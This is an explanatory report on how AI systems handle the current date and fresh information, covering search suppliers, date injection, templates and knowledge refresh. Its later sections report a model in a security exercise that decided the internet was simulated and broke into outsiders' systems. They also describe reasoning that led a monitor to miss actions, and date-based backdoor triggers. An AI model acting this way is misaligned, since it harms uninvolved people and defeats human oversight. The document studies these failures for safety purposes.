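AI products that cite different pages may still get their search data from the same supplier. Building a web index is expensive, and many AI companies buy search data from others. Brave, which sells such data, says it supplies most of the ten leading language models and is the only search index provider for some of them. Those are a seller's claims about its own product, but if they're roughly right, a gap in Brave's index could affect several companies' models at once.

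Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index*, a study by a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, reports that ChatGPT combines its own index with at least eight outside providers. Peec AI notes in its documentation that several of these providers appear to collect their results from Google, so the sources are less varied than they seem. The study also reports that ChatGPT saves pages instead of fetching them live. This makes answers faster, but if a publisher corrects a page, copies of the model could keep reading the old version until the saved one is updated.

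Systems that share a search index may still use different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources in Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, which are all Google products.

The clearest example of a shared failure is an outage. On May 23, 2024, Microsoft's Bing search engine failed for about five hours, starting around 1:30 a.m. Eastern time. Services from several companies failed with it because they relied on Bing. Search Engine Land's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage* lists Copilot, ChatGPT's web search, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia among them.

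Five hours is less than 0.06% of a year, so an outage like this would barely change a product's annual error rate. But during those hours, searches failed across several products at once. ChatGPT users who tried to search received error messages, according to Slashdot's *Thursday's Bing API Outage Took Down DuckDuckGo, Copilot, and ChatGPT Search*. That is inconvenient but fairly safe, because users know the search didn't work. If a product instead answered from memory without telling users that the search had failed, the whole fleet would go back to giving outdated answers.

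Having several suppliers makes a complete outage less likely but could make a partial one harder to notice, since the product would keep producing answers with sources while one supplier was missing. Operators can watch for this by regularly asking the product questions whose answers changed recently and checking the replies against a dated record.

### The first hours of an event

Right after an event, the newest pages may be false and the accurate ones may not exist yet. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a Ryanair plane's window, an AI-generated picture of the cabin spread on social media. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explained that it didn't match real photos of the damage. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about the picture, most said it was real. Some gave the right answer days later and cited Full Fact's articles.

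A ranking that favours recent pages offers little protection, because the false page is recent too. Shared sources did help with the later corrections, since one good article was enough to correct several models. But anyone who asked before that article appeared got the wrong answer.

People also plant false pages. Pro-Kremlin websites publish large volumes of propaganda, and some of it ends up in chatbots' answers. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false news claims. The Decoder reported that Claude repeated them in 10% of cases, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in about 47%. In the same test a year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every false claim.

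*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a newer test with more encouraging results, in which NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR published the results at the end of August. Fact checkers had probably had weeks or months to respond to most of them, so the test is a poor guide to how the same chatbots would handle a false story that had just appeared.

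## What writing the date into the prompt does and does not change

If a model whose training data ended in 2024 searches for "minimum wage 2024" in December 2026, even an excellent search engine will return old pages. An easy way to prevent this is *date injection*, which means writing the current date into the text a model receives at the start of a session.

When a session starts, the software around the model reads a clock and adds the date to the system prompt, which comes before the user's question. Meta's *Llama 3.1* page describes a format in which the system prompt begins with the month the training data ended (December 2023) and today's date. The model can use today's date to work out how long a user has until a January 31 deadline, or to put the right year in a search query.

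Open WebUI is a chat program that people can run on their own servers. According to its *Temporal Awareness (Date & Time)*, the operator types a placeholder called CURRENT_DATE into the instructions, and the program replaces it with the date, such as 2026-12-05, before sending the request. If the operator leaves the placeholder out, the model gets no date.

### When nobody supplies a date

Companies' own apps often add the date to the prompt. Anthropic has said that its Claude apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, though a newer version of the page gives other examples of what the apps supply and is less clear about the date. When a program calls a model directly, the model may not get the date unless the developer adds it. A developer asked on Google's forum, in *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, whether Google's programming interface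 adds it. Another developer thought it didn't, and a third agreed after a quick test, but none of them spoke for Google.

Without a date in the prompt, the model has to rely on its training or on clues in the conversation. In January 2026, a developer posting as raoul described showing Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date (*Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*). The model assumed the year was about 2024 and treated the date as a bug in the log.

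Clues about the date can also mislead a model. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, notes that a model may infer the date from file timestamps. If the files haven't changed for six months, the inferred date may be six months old. The model then misreads words like "today" and "tomorrow", and the schedules it writes for automatic jobs can be wrong.

The date can also be missing from just one part of a product. In *AI-bot mist datum op chat only* (2024), a user of the forum software Discourse asked its bot in July 2024 when the next full moon would be, and it answered October 28, 2023. The user got errors like this in live chat but not in private messages or forum topics. The software most likely supplied the date in private messages and topics but not in chat, though the post doesn't confirm this.

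### Choosing among facts the model has learned

Writing the date into the prompt doesn't give a model any news. A model with a January 2026 cutoff that sees a December 2026 date can work out that its information is at least ten months old, but it can't learn from the date who has won an election since.

The date can help a model choose among facts it learned in training. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Bartek and colleagues (2024) placed different dates before statements about who the US president was. The small model Llama 3.2 3B assigned probabilities to Trump and Biden that shifted with their terms in office. For dates after the end of 2023, when its training data stopped, the model could only extrapolate.

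The format of the date made a small difference. Herel and colleagues had three small models pick the most likely date for a news event. The models got the year right 31.5% of the time when dates were written as sentences, such as "It is 16 September, 2023", and 26.7% of the time when they were written like 2023-09-16, the format Open WebUI inserts. Dating an old event is a different task from using today's date, so this is only a weak reason to prefer the sentence.

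Having the right date doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, as the experiment with one outdated document and two question dates showed.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured the effect of putting the year in the prompt, using two estimates of the year a model treats as current.

A model's *stated year* is the average, rounded to a whole number, of the years it gives in answer to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

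The *implied year* comes from the model's choice of verb tense. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" counted as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. After repeating this for every year in a range, they took the implied year to be the first year for which

Probability of past tense < Probability of present or future tense

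For example, when given a year before 2022, Llama 3.1 8B mostly continued in the past tense. It first switched tense at 2022, although its training data runs to December 2023. Across 13 models that had not yet had conversational training, the year implied by the tense switch differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, about ten months.

This seems to come from how often the training text combines each year with each tense. OLMo2-1B, a model with public training data, was trained on two collections of text, one after the other. Its implied year was 2021 after the first and 2023 after the second. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases like "In 2020 there was" in samples of the two collections, the counts implied 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second.

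One test of date injection put "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250 into the instructions of a version of OLMo2-1B that had been trained with a similar line in its instructions. The model's stated year was exactly right for 94.6% of the 351 target years and off by 0.45 years on average, but its implied year was right for only 1.7%. In a version without that training, the stated year was right for 50.7% and the implied year for 1.4%, so the small model needed some training with such lines to repeat the injected year reliably.

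The 1.7% success rate probably understates how well date injection works in practice, because most of the 351 target years are ones no operator would ever inject, like 1900 or 2250. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so every success must have been in that window. The model therefore got about six of those 12 years right (1.7% of 351). It got both measures right for 2029, so a date a few years after the cutoff can change the tense as well, though not reliably.

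They also tried newer and larger models, again counting only exact matches:

| Model | Stated year right | Implied year right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
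| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The best model got the implied year right for just over half of the target years, and larger models did not reliably do better on either measure. Gemma3-27B did far worse than Gemma3-12B on the stated year. The scoring may partly explain this, because it averages the stated year over ten prompts. If the target is 1950 and the model answers 1950 nine times but sets one story in 2024, the average rounds to 1957 and counts as wrong. An operator should still test whether a particular model uses the date line, since a newer or larger model won't necessarily use it better.

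### Changing the year in the weights

Developers can also try to change the current year through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight versions of OLMo2-1B on sample conversations in which they shifted every year by a fixed amount, so that in one version 2023 became 2223. In all eight, the stated year moved to within one year of the target.

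They then tried weight editing, which changes selected weights to replace a particular association. An edit aimed at the stated year matched it to all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

The table compares the implied years from the three methods, starting with the version trained to use a year in its instructions:

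| Target year | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

The two measures probably respond differently because they depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a simple internal signal for the year that they could swap to change the verb tense. They found no comparable pathway for the stated year, because the parts of the model that affected the answer changed with the wording of the question.

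For a fleet, the paper's most important finding may be how fine-tuning affects a model when the prompt gives no date. Before fine-tuning, OLMo2-1B's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model assigned the years it chose a probability of about 6%. After the standard fine-tuning on conversations, it answered 2023 every time, with a probability of about 60%.

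A repeat of the fine-tuning left out every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed almost every mention of a year. The model still settled on a single year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%, and it gave no year for one of the ten prompts. So learning to follow instructions was enough to remove the scatter, while the years in the examples affected which year the model chose and probably made it more confident.

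Copies of the original model would often disagree about the year when users phrased the question differently, and an operator could notice the disagreement. The fine-tuned copies would all answer 2023, even in 2026.

It's much less clear how the implied year affects real work. A model that has been given the date December 2026 might still write that a 2025 election "will" take place, but van Adrichem and colleagues didn't measure such mistakes. Completing "In 2025 there" is a narrow test. They did all the retraining and editing on a model with one billion weights, and the largest model they tested had 27 billion, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

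The implied year also doesn't summarize the model's knowledge. In another test, OLMo2 models had to give the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, they gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an outdated answer 81% of the time. The prompts contained no injected date, so the test can't show whether one would have helped.

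### Google's year reminder

In *提示設計策略*, a Chinese-language version of its prompting guide, Google recommends that developers add a paragraph to their standing instructions for Gemini 3 Flash. The paragraph is an instruction to follow the supplied date when writing search queries, and it ends with the reminder "Remember it is 2026 this year." The developer's software still has to supply the date.

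The year in that sentence is fixed text, not a placeholder. *Gemini 3 プロンプトエンジニアリングガイド*, a Japanese guide posted on December 21, 2025, reproduces the same paragraph with 2025 in it. That year became wrong eleven days later, on January 1, 2026. Google has evidently updated its page since, but that doesn't update the copies developers have already pasted into their products.

On January 1, 2027, the reminder's current wording will be wrong in every product that still contains it. A product that also injects a live date will then give its model two different years, and Google's guide doesn't cover which one the model should follow. If the model follows the reminder, it could search for 2026 tax rates when a user asks for the current ones. The results would be official pages with correct figures for the previous year, so the user and the operator might both miss the mistake.

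A year typed into the prompt by hand goes out of date, which developers can avoid by having the software fill in the year from a clock. A typed year may also fail while it's still correct. In *Bot mistakes days of the week*, a developer complained that a voice agent kept using 2024 although the prompt gave the year as 2025. Another developer inserted a live clock reading with a named time zone, and that worked. These are two users' experiences rather than a controlled comparison, but the live reading is the better choice either way because it stays current.

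### Wrong dates from templates

Developers who run open models use a template, a small file that arranges the instructions and messages in the format the model expects. The template can also supply a wrong date when nobody has typed one. One Llama-style template on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *chat template.jinja*, inserts "26 Jul 2024" whenever the calling program provides no date. In December 2026, a model run this way would receive a date more than two years old.

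A later version of *chat template.jinja* reads the clock if the surrounding software allows it and otherwise uses the old date. This is an improvement, but the same model can now have the right date on one server and July 2024 on another. A developer who tests it on the first server won't see the fault.

The Stanford results suggest that many models would use a wrong date if given one. Nearly all the years that van Adrichem and colleagues injected were false, and several models repeated every one of them. A model that reliably uses a correct date may therefore use an incorrect one just as reliably. In some ways that's worse than having no date, since a model without one might search for it or ask the user.

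The old default's one advantage is that it keeps the prompt the same from day to day. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, a developer posting as chrisjcundy objected that adding the current date made a model's outputs depend on the date in an unintuitive way. Experiments by Sanz-Guerrero, Zahran and their colleagues support that complaint, since changing only the date changed answers to questions that had nothing to do with time. Leaving the date out is reasonable for a fixed test or a batch of arithmetic problems, but an operator answering questions about deadlines needs the real date and has to accept some variation.

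If all the copies received a wrong date from the same template, comparing them won't reveal the error. But ordinary software can check the date against an independent clock before sending the prompt, which is easier than checking most facts a model might get wrong.

### Time zones

A working clock can still give a user the wrong date. In Open WebUI, a chat in the browser gets the user's local time, while automatic jobs and requests from other programs get the server's local time. Servers often run on UTC, the international reference time. At 9 p.m. in Los Angeles in summer, it's already 4 a.m. the next day in UTC, so an automatic job run on such a server for a user there would get tomorrow's date.

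Los Angeles is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so a UTC date is a day ahead there from 5 p.m. to midnight, or 29% of the day. A daily test at noon would never catch the error. If a whole fleet in Los Angeles used UTC, all of its copies would have the wrong date during those hours and the right date otherwise. In the earlier formula, the average error rate is 0.29 and the correlation is one.

In Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of UTC, the date would instead be a day behind until 9 a.m. A report generated automatically at 8 a.m. would carry yesterday's date every day. Setting the server to local time fixes this if the service's users are all in one place, but a service with users around the world needs each user's time zone.

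### Sessions that last past midnight

A date written into the prompt at the start of a session may be wrong by the time the session ends. On June 23, 2026, a user of the coding program Cursor asked its agent to process "today's" files, which were in folders named by date. The agent processed the June 22 folder until the user corrected it, according to the user's report, *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026). The conversation had begun on an earlier day, and the prompt still contained that day's date. The running summary of the chat also pointed to the June 22 folder.

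The software could rewrite the date at midnight, but this would mean repeating work. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so services save the results and reuse them as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the opening instructions change in *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding tool, the service must process everything after them again, according to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page.

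gu-log's *Inside Claude Code's Prompt Caching* (2026) describes a cheaper solution. Claude Code leaves the opening instructions alone and adds a reminder to the next message, such as "it's now Wednesday". The saved work remains usable, but the prompt then contains both days and the model has to use the newer one. In the Cursor case a reminder might not have been enough, because the summary would still have pointed to the old folder.

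At midnight, the date in the prompt becomes wrong in every open session, while sessions that start later get the right date. A help desk with five-minute chats would have few sessions open then, but a company running coding agents for days at a time could have thousands. If a main agent passes its own date line to its helpers, even a helper that started this morning could have last week's date.

Another option is to let the model look up the time when it needs to. Open WebUI offers tools that return the current time or work out a past date, such as three days ago. They can't work out a future date like next Friday, so the model has to do that itself, and its date arithmetic isn't always dependable. A developer on Google's forum gave several Gemini models a list of dates and found they got many of the weekdays wrong.

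Like search routing, a clock tool helps only if the model calls it. If the instructions already contain Tuesday's date, little in them would lead the model to check whether it's now Wednesday.

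## When a model disbelieves the date or changes its behaviour because of it

A correct date from a working clock may not help if the model treats it as invented. If a model's training data ends in December 2024, the data may still mention November 2025, but only in forecasts, schedules, fiction and mistakes. Based on that data, an article that describes November 2025 as past looks like fiction. This pattern stops being reliable once people start using the model, because the correct current date is then always later than the cutoff.

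More evidence doesn't always correct the mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

Odds that the setting is real, after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if real / chance of the evidence if invented)

Suppose the setting starts with a 1% chance of being real. A news article that is ten times as likely to appear in a real setting as in one that isn't raises the chance to about 9%. A second independent article like it raises the chance to 50%, and a third to 91%.

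That only works if the alternative is a clumsy fake. If the alternative is a complete replica of the world, including all the matching articles, each article is equally likely either way. The ratio is then 1, and the chance stays at 1% however many articles the model reads. Models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but their written reasoning can get stuck in the same way. All copies of a model learned from the same text, so they're all prone to the same doubt.

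### Karpathy's exchange with Gemini 3

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it the date. The news site BusinessGhana reports that Gemini's initial training data stopped in 2024. The model replied that it was still 2024 and that Karpathy was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images.

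The news was real, so the model was inventing support for a conclusion it had already reached.

Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. With search on, Gemini found the same news for itself, accepted the date and apologised, writing that its "internal clock was wrong".

The facts were the same, but they now came from Google's own search tool instead of the user. A user can easily paste in a forged article, but forging search results is much harder, so some distrust of pasted evidence is reasonable. Gemini's mistake was to give 2024 such a high initial probability that forgery seemed more likely than a year having passed.

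The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* relies on Karpathy's own posts about the exchange. The posts describe one conversation, so they can't show how often other copies would argue the same way.

### Real news treated as a hypothetical

A model could disbelieve the date even with search switched on. In February 2026, a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from the reasoning it displayed before answering. When the user asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they had 2026 dates and referred to a second Trump term. When the user asked about the leading language models, its reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both were real products.

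A third question was about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. In its reasoning, Gemini described the search results as almost certainly simulated and treated the supplied date of February 12, 2026 as further evidence of a test.

According to the user, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway. It answered within what it treated as a hypothetical scenario, and because that scenario was the real world, the answer was right. Its disbelief mostly added time and computation.

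There is more risk when a question has no single correct answer. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini's reasoning leaned towards treating the question as a request for predictions or fiction. A forecast written as if it were news could easily mislead someone. (The user chose these examples, so they don't give a failure rate.)

Playing along is also much less safe for an agent that can act on other people's computers.

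### A "future-dated" replica of the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In one of them, an internal research model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to find hidden text on a practice machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

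Partway through, the practice machine shut down automatically. The model went looking for it, reached the public internet, and spent roughly 50,000 tokens on whether that internet was real. During this stretch its reasoning asked whether the real date might not be June 2026 and whether the whole exercise ran in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". (One image description in the assessment attributes these words to Claude Mythos 5, but the caption and the surrounding section attribute them to the internal model.)

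The model concluded that its surroundings were simulated. It later tried to get into several outsiders' systems and succeeded with one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

Further evidence can't easily rule out a sealed replica. When a service later behaved just as the real one would, this counted in the model's reasoning as a sign of a faithful replica.

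The date was one of several clues. A well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which suggested a simulation, but the security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, were genuine. None of the experiments Anthropic describes changed only the date, so they don't show how much it contributed.

Anthropic blames biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). To test for bias, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence to a separate copy of the internal model, which judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet. In the original session, the model had labelled only 31% that way. Anthropic also replayed the original deliberation many times, and in 75% of the replays the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so many copies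 in the same position would have made the same mistake.

Comparing copies does little to expose outdated facts, but a second copy could help with this error, because much of it built up in the text of one session. A copy that hadn't read that session judged the evidence better than the one that had.

A checker that reads the session's reasoning can lose that advantage. In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

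Anthropic's follow-up tests produced a clearer mistake about the date. One model was given the date August 1, 2026, but assumed that the real year was 2025 and inferred that real certificates would have 2025 dates. The model was right that the setting was simulated, but the same reasoning would have led it to judge a real website's 2026 certificate to be fake.

### Whether the season affects a model's work

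A model can also accept the date and behave differently because of it. In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, and some suspected it had learned from human writing to do less work around the holidays. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, which called the "winter break" explanation unproven.

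The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date affects GPT-4 Turbo's answers by giving it the same programming task with a May date and a December date, 477 times each. The December answers were about 5% shorter on average, and according to his statistical test, the difference was far too large to be due to random sampling.

DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers aren't normally distributed. This matters less because averages of 477 answers should be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't.

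A bigger weakness is that Lynch used one task and two dates. When Zahran and colleagues swapped one ordinary date for another, answer length changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Such changes may cancel out over many different tasks, but they can't when the test repeats a single task. A 5% gap could therefore come from any change of date, whether or not it involves winter.

The full-year experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is a better test for a seasonal effect, though it measured accuracy and not effort. Across 27 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice test, the median correlation between accuracy and the day of the year was 0.02. Some combinations improved over the year and others got worse, with correlations from −0.40 to 0.53. The models' scores also didn't move together, as they would have if most models had slumped in December. This is good evidence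 against a general winter slump in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out shorter answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't among the nine models tested.

The models may react to a new date just as they react to any small change in the instructions. Using six different wordings of the instructions changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B about as much as changing the date did.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 each day from December 3 to 9, 2025. Its accuracy varied by up to 4% on a set of hard science questions, while repeat runs on the same date gave identical scores. OpenAI's servers supplied the date, so the researchers couldn't set it. An unannounced change to the service during the week could also have contributed to the variation.

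Some models behave unusually at certain times of year. January dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as its median date did. Zahran and colleagues also tested detectors that read this model's internal activity to spot harmful requests. The detectors normally missed 2.4% of these requests, but they missed 3.7–4.4% with dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January. An operator relying on them would have slightly weaker protection on those days, in every session at once.

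The date also affected the model's own safeguards. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had got past these safeguards under one date and tried them under eight others. On any one of those dates, 15% to 32% of the prompts failed, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A safety team therefore can't assume that an attack that fails today will fail tomorrow.

### Behaviour tied to a date

Training can tie a model's behaviour to the date much more tightly. Someone who controls the training data can include examples in which the model acts one way under some dates and another way under others, and training adjusts the weights to reproduce both patterns. Zahran and colleagues note that dates can work as backdoor triggers, which are inputs that switch on a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show.

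A model like this could pass every ordinary test before the trigger date. On that date, the normal date line would give every new session the same cue, and the whole fleet could change on the same day. An attacker who can alter the date can also set off the behaviour early. Van Adrichem and colleagues list this among the dangers of a model's flawed sense of the current time.

Date-dependent behaviour can also arise by accident. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million dates, from the years 0000 to 9999, for those that most changed each model's output. The worst dates severely reduced the performance of two Llama models. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 36.5 percentage points.

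Many of the answers that went from right to wrong were refusals. Llama-3.2-3B did badly when given dates in 1963, and refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the tests. The models' replies often contained objections to the date, such as a statement that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 and the year was apparently 3846.

The Llama models' template prints the cutoff next to the date, so the mismatch is visible in the prompt. Moving the printed cutoff to before the 1941 and 1963 dates removed most of the accuracy loss in Llama-3.2-3B. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of the loss, so the order of the two dates doesn't fully explain it. The other four models' templates print a cutoff too, and none of those models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy.

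An operator is unlikely to send the year 3846. Zahran and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, compared with the baseline date, for any date they scored from 2024 to 2026. They also tried January 1, 1970 and January 1, 2000, which a broken clock can produce, and accuracy rose or fell by at most about six points.

Developers can look for such behaviour by testing a model under future dates before they release it, but they could still miss a particular bad date, including one chosen as a deliberate trigger. When Zahran and colleagues set the date to July 14 of every year, Llama-3.1-8B never lost more than 5.2 points on general knowledge or school mathematics. Their wider search found dates that lowered its scores by 36.5 points on general knowledge and 28.1 on school mathematics.

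### How far a model should trust a stated date

If a model accepts any date it is given, someone who can change the date could make an expired permission look valid or a future deadline look as if it has passed. But a model that doubts dates may reject real news, refuse ordinary questions or treat other people's computers as part of a simulated exercise.

Suppose a share f of sessions contains a false date. Accepting a false date causes an average harm A, and doubting a true one causes an average harm D. Always doubting is better than always accepting only if

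f × A > (1 − f) × D

If one session in a thousand has a false date, a model should doubt the date only if accepting a false one is more than 999 times as harmful as doubting a true one. That's hard to imagine for a help desk, so its model should normally accept the date. It's more plausible for a service that releases confidential documents on a set day, but that service should have ordinary software check the clock before releasing anything, because a language model's judgement is an unreliable safeguard.

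A model can also trust some dates more than others. A date from the operator's software is usually better evidence than one that a user types or a web page contains. Using this distinction, Gemini could have questioned the articles Karpathy pasted without treating a supplied date as proof that it was being tested.

Training against manipulation may make the balance harder to get right. Attackers sometimes hide false claims or instructions in the text a model reads, and developers train models to resist them. A model that learns to distrust surprising text could also distrust surprising but true news. This might explain some of Gemini's behaviour, though it's only a guess.

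Doubt about the date is much less dangerous if it doesn't change what the model is willing to do. A model that mistakes a simulation for the real world may leave an exercise unfinished, but one that makes the opposite mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic considers it worrying for a model to conclude that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even when the setting really is simulated.

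A model can behave worse when it treats a situation as a possible test. In tests of its behaviour, Gemini has sometimes taken undesired actions because it treated a contrived setting as a puzzle or a game without consequences.

Correcting the belief helps some models more than others. Anthropic replayed the internal model's session from the point where it had stopped its attack. The model backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the setting was real, and in none when the statement called the setting a simulation.

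Claude Mythos 5 responded differently, in a way that suggests a model like it could accept the correct date and still do harm. Adding more signs of the real internet at one point in its session raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told unambiguously that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

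Training can reduce the bias. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises about respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the median was 4 for Mythos 5 and 2 for the other version. Neither score measures doubts about the date separately. Developers could also address those doubts by training a model to expect that time has passed since its cutoff.

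Operators can also give a model an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal model's session with an added instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that the practice machine was gone. In the original session, it began its long argument about whether the internet was real only after that discovery.

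## Updating what the model knows

Knowing the date doesn't tell a model what has happened since its training, so developers also need a *knowledge refresh*, a change to the model's weights or standing instructions that adds newer facts. They can train a new model, continue training an existing one on recent text, edit single facts in the weights, or add a notice to the instructions.

### The age of a model in use

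Suppose developers release a model L months after its knowledge cutoff and replace it R months later. Its knowledge is L months old on its first day and L + R months old on its last. If people use it steadily in between, then

Average age = L + R/2

If a model is released six months after its training data ends (L = 6) and replaced every 12 months (R = 12), its knowledge is 12 months old on average while it is in use, and 18 months old at most. Halving either number lowers the average to 9 months. Replacing the model every six months also lowers the maximum to 12 months, while releasing it three months sooner lowers the maximum only to 15.

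The cutoffs below come from the makers' own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The lag runs from the end of the cutoff month to the first release. (For Gemini, the release date is the one that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives for the model's card.)

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | First release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
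| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Just under 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 in some subjects, January 2025 in others | September 2, 2026 | 5 or 19 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months |

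Except for Gemini's older subjects, these lags are all under six months. Developers can also replace models quickly. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, so for a customer who switched that day, Fable 5's knowledge was 5.7 months old on average while in use, and 7 months old at most.

But a new version doesn't always bring newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same June cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, from July, lists the same March 2026 cutoff as the September card for 3.8 Flash. In the formula, R should count only replacements that move the cutoff.

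Customers may also keep a model long after its successor appears, and faster releases don't help them until they switch. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, commits on its *GPT-6 Astra* page to offering that model until at least September 8, 2027, when the model's knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Switching also takes work. For example, Anthropic lists three changes in Fable 5.1 that can break software written for Fable 5.

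### A new training run

In a new training run, developers start with fresh weights and train on old and new text together. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports training data of more than 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic collected some of this data in July 2026, the month of release, although it lists the model's cutoff as May.

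Retraining from scratch on both old and recent text shouldn't make the model lose old knowledge as it gains new. But it requires repeating all the computation, and because every weight changes, operators have to retest even behaviour unrelated to the news. Including recent text also doesn't guarantee that the model will give the new fact, since the models trained on text about Vietnam's reform still gave the old province.

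### Continued training and forgetting

Continued training starts from the existing weights and uses mostly recent text. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, but the same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so learning something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual protection is *replay*, which means mixing older text into the new.

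In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates. They trained models with 3 billion weights on web pages from May 2013, then on 113 later snapshots of the web, one at a time, up to July 2024. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The table shows their results converted to percentage differences from a model trained from scratch on every snapshot.

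| Test text | New text only | Half old text | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web, earlier months | +8.5% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| General web, current month | −1.1% | +0.7% | +3.8% |
| Mathematics answers, current | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
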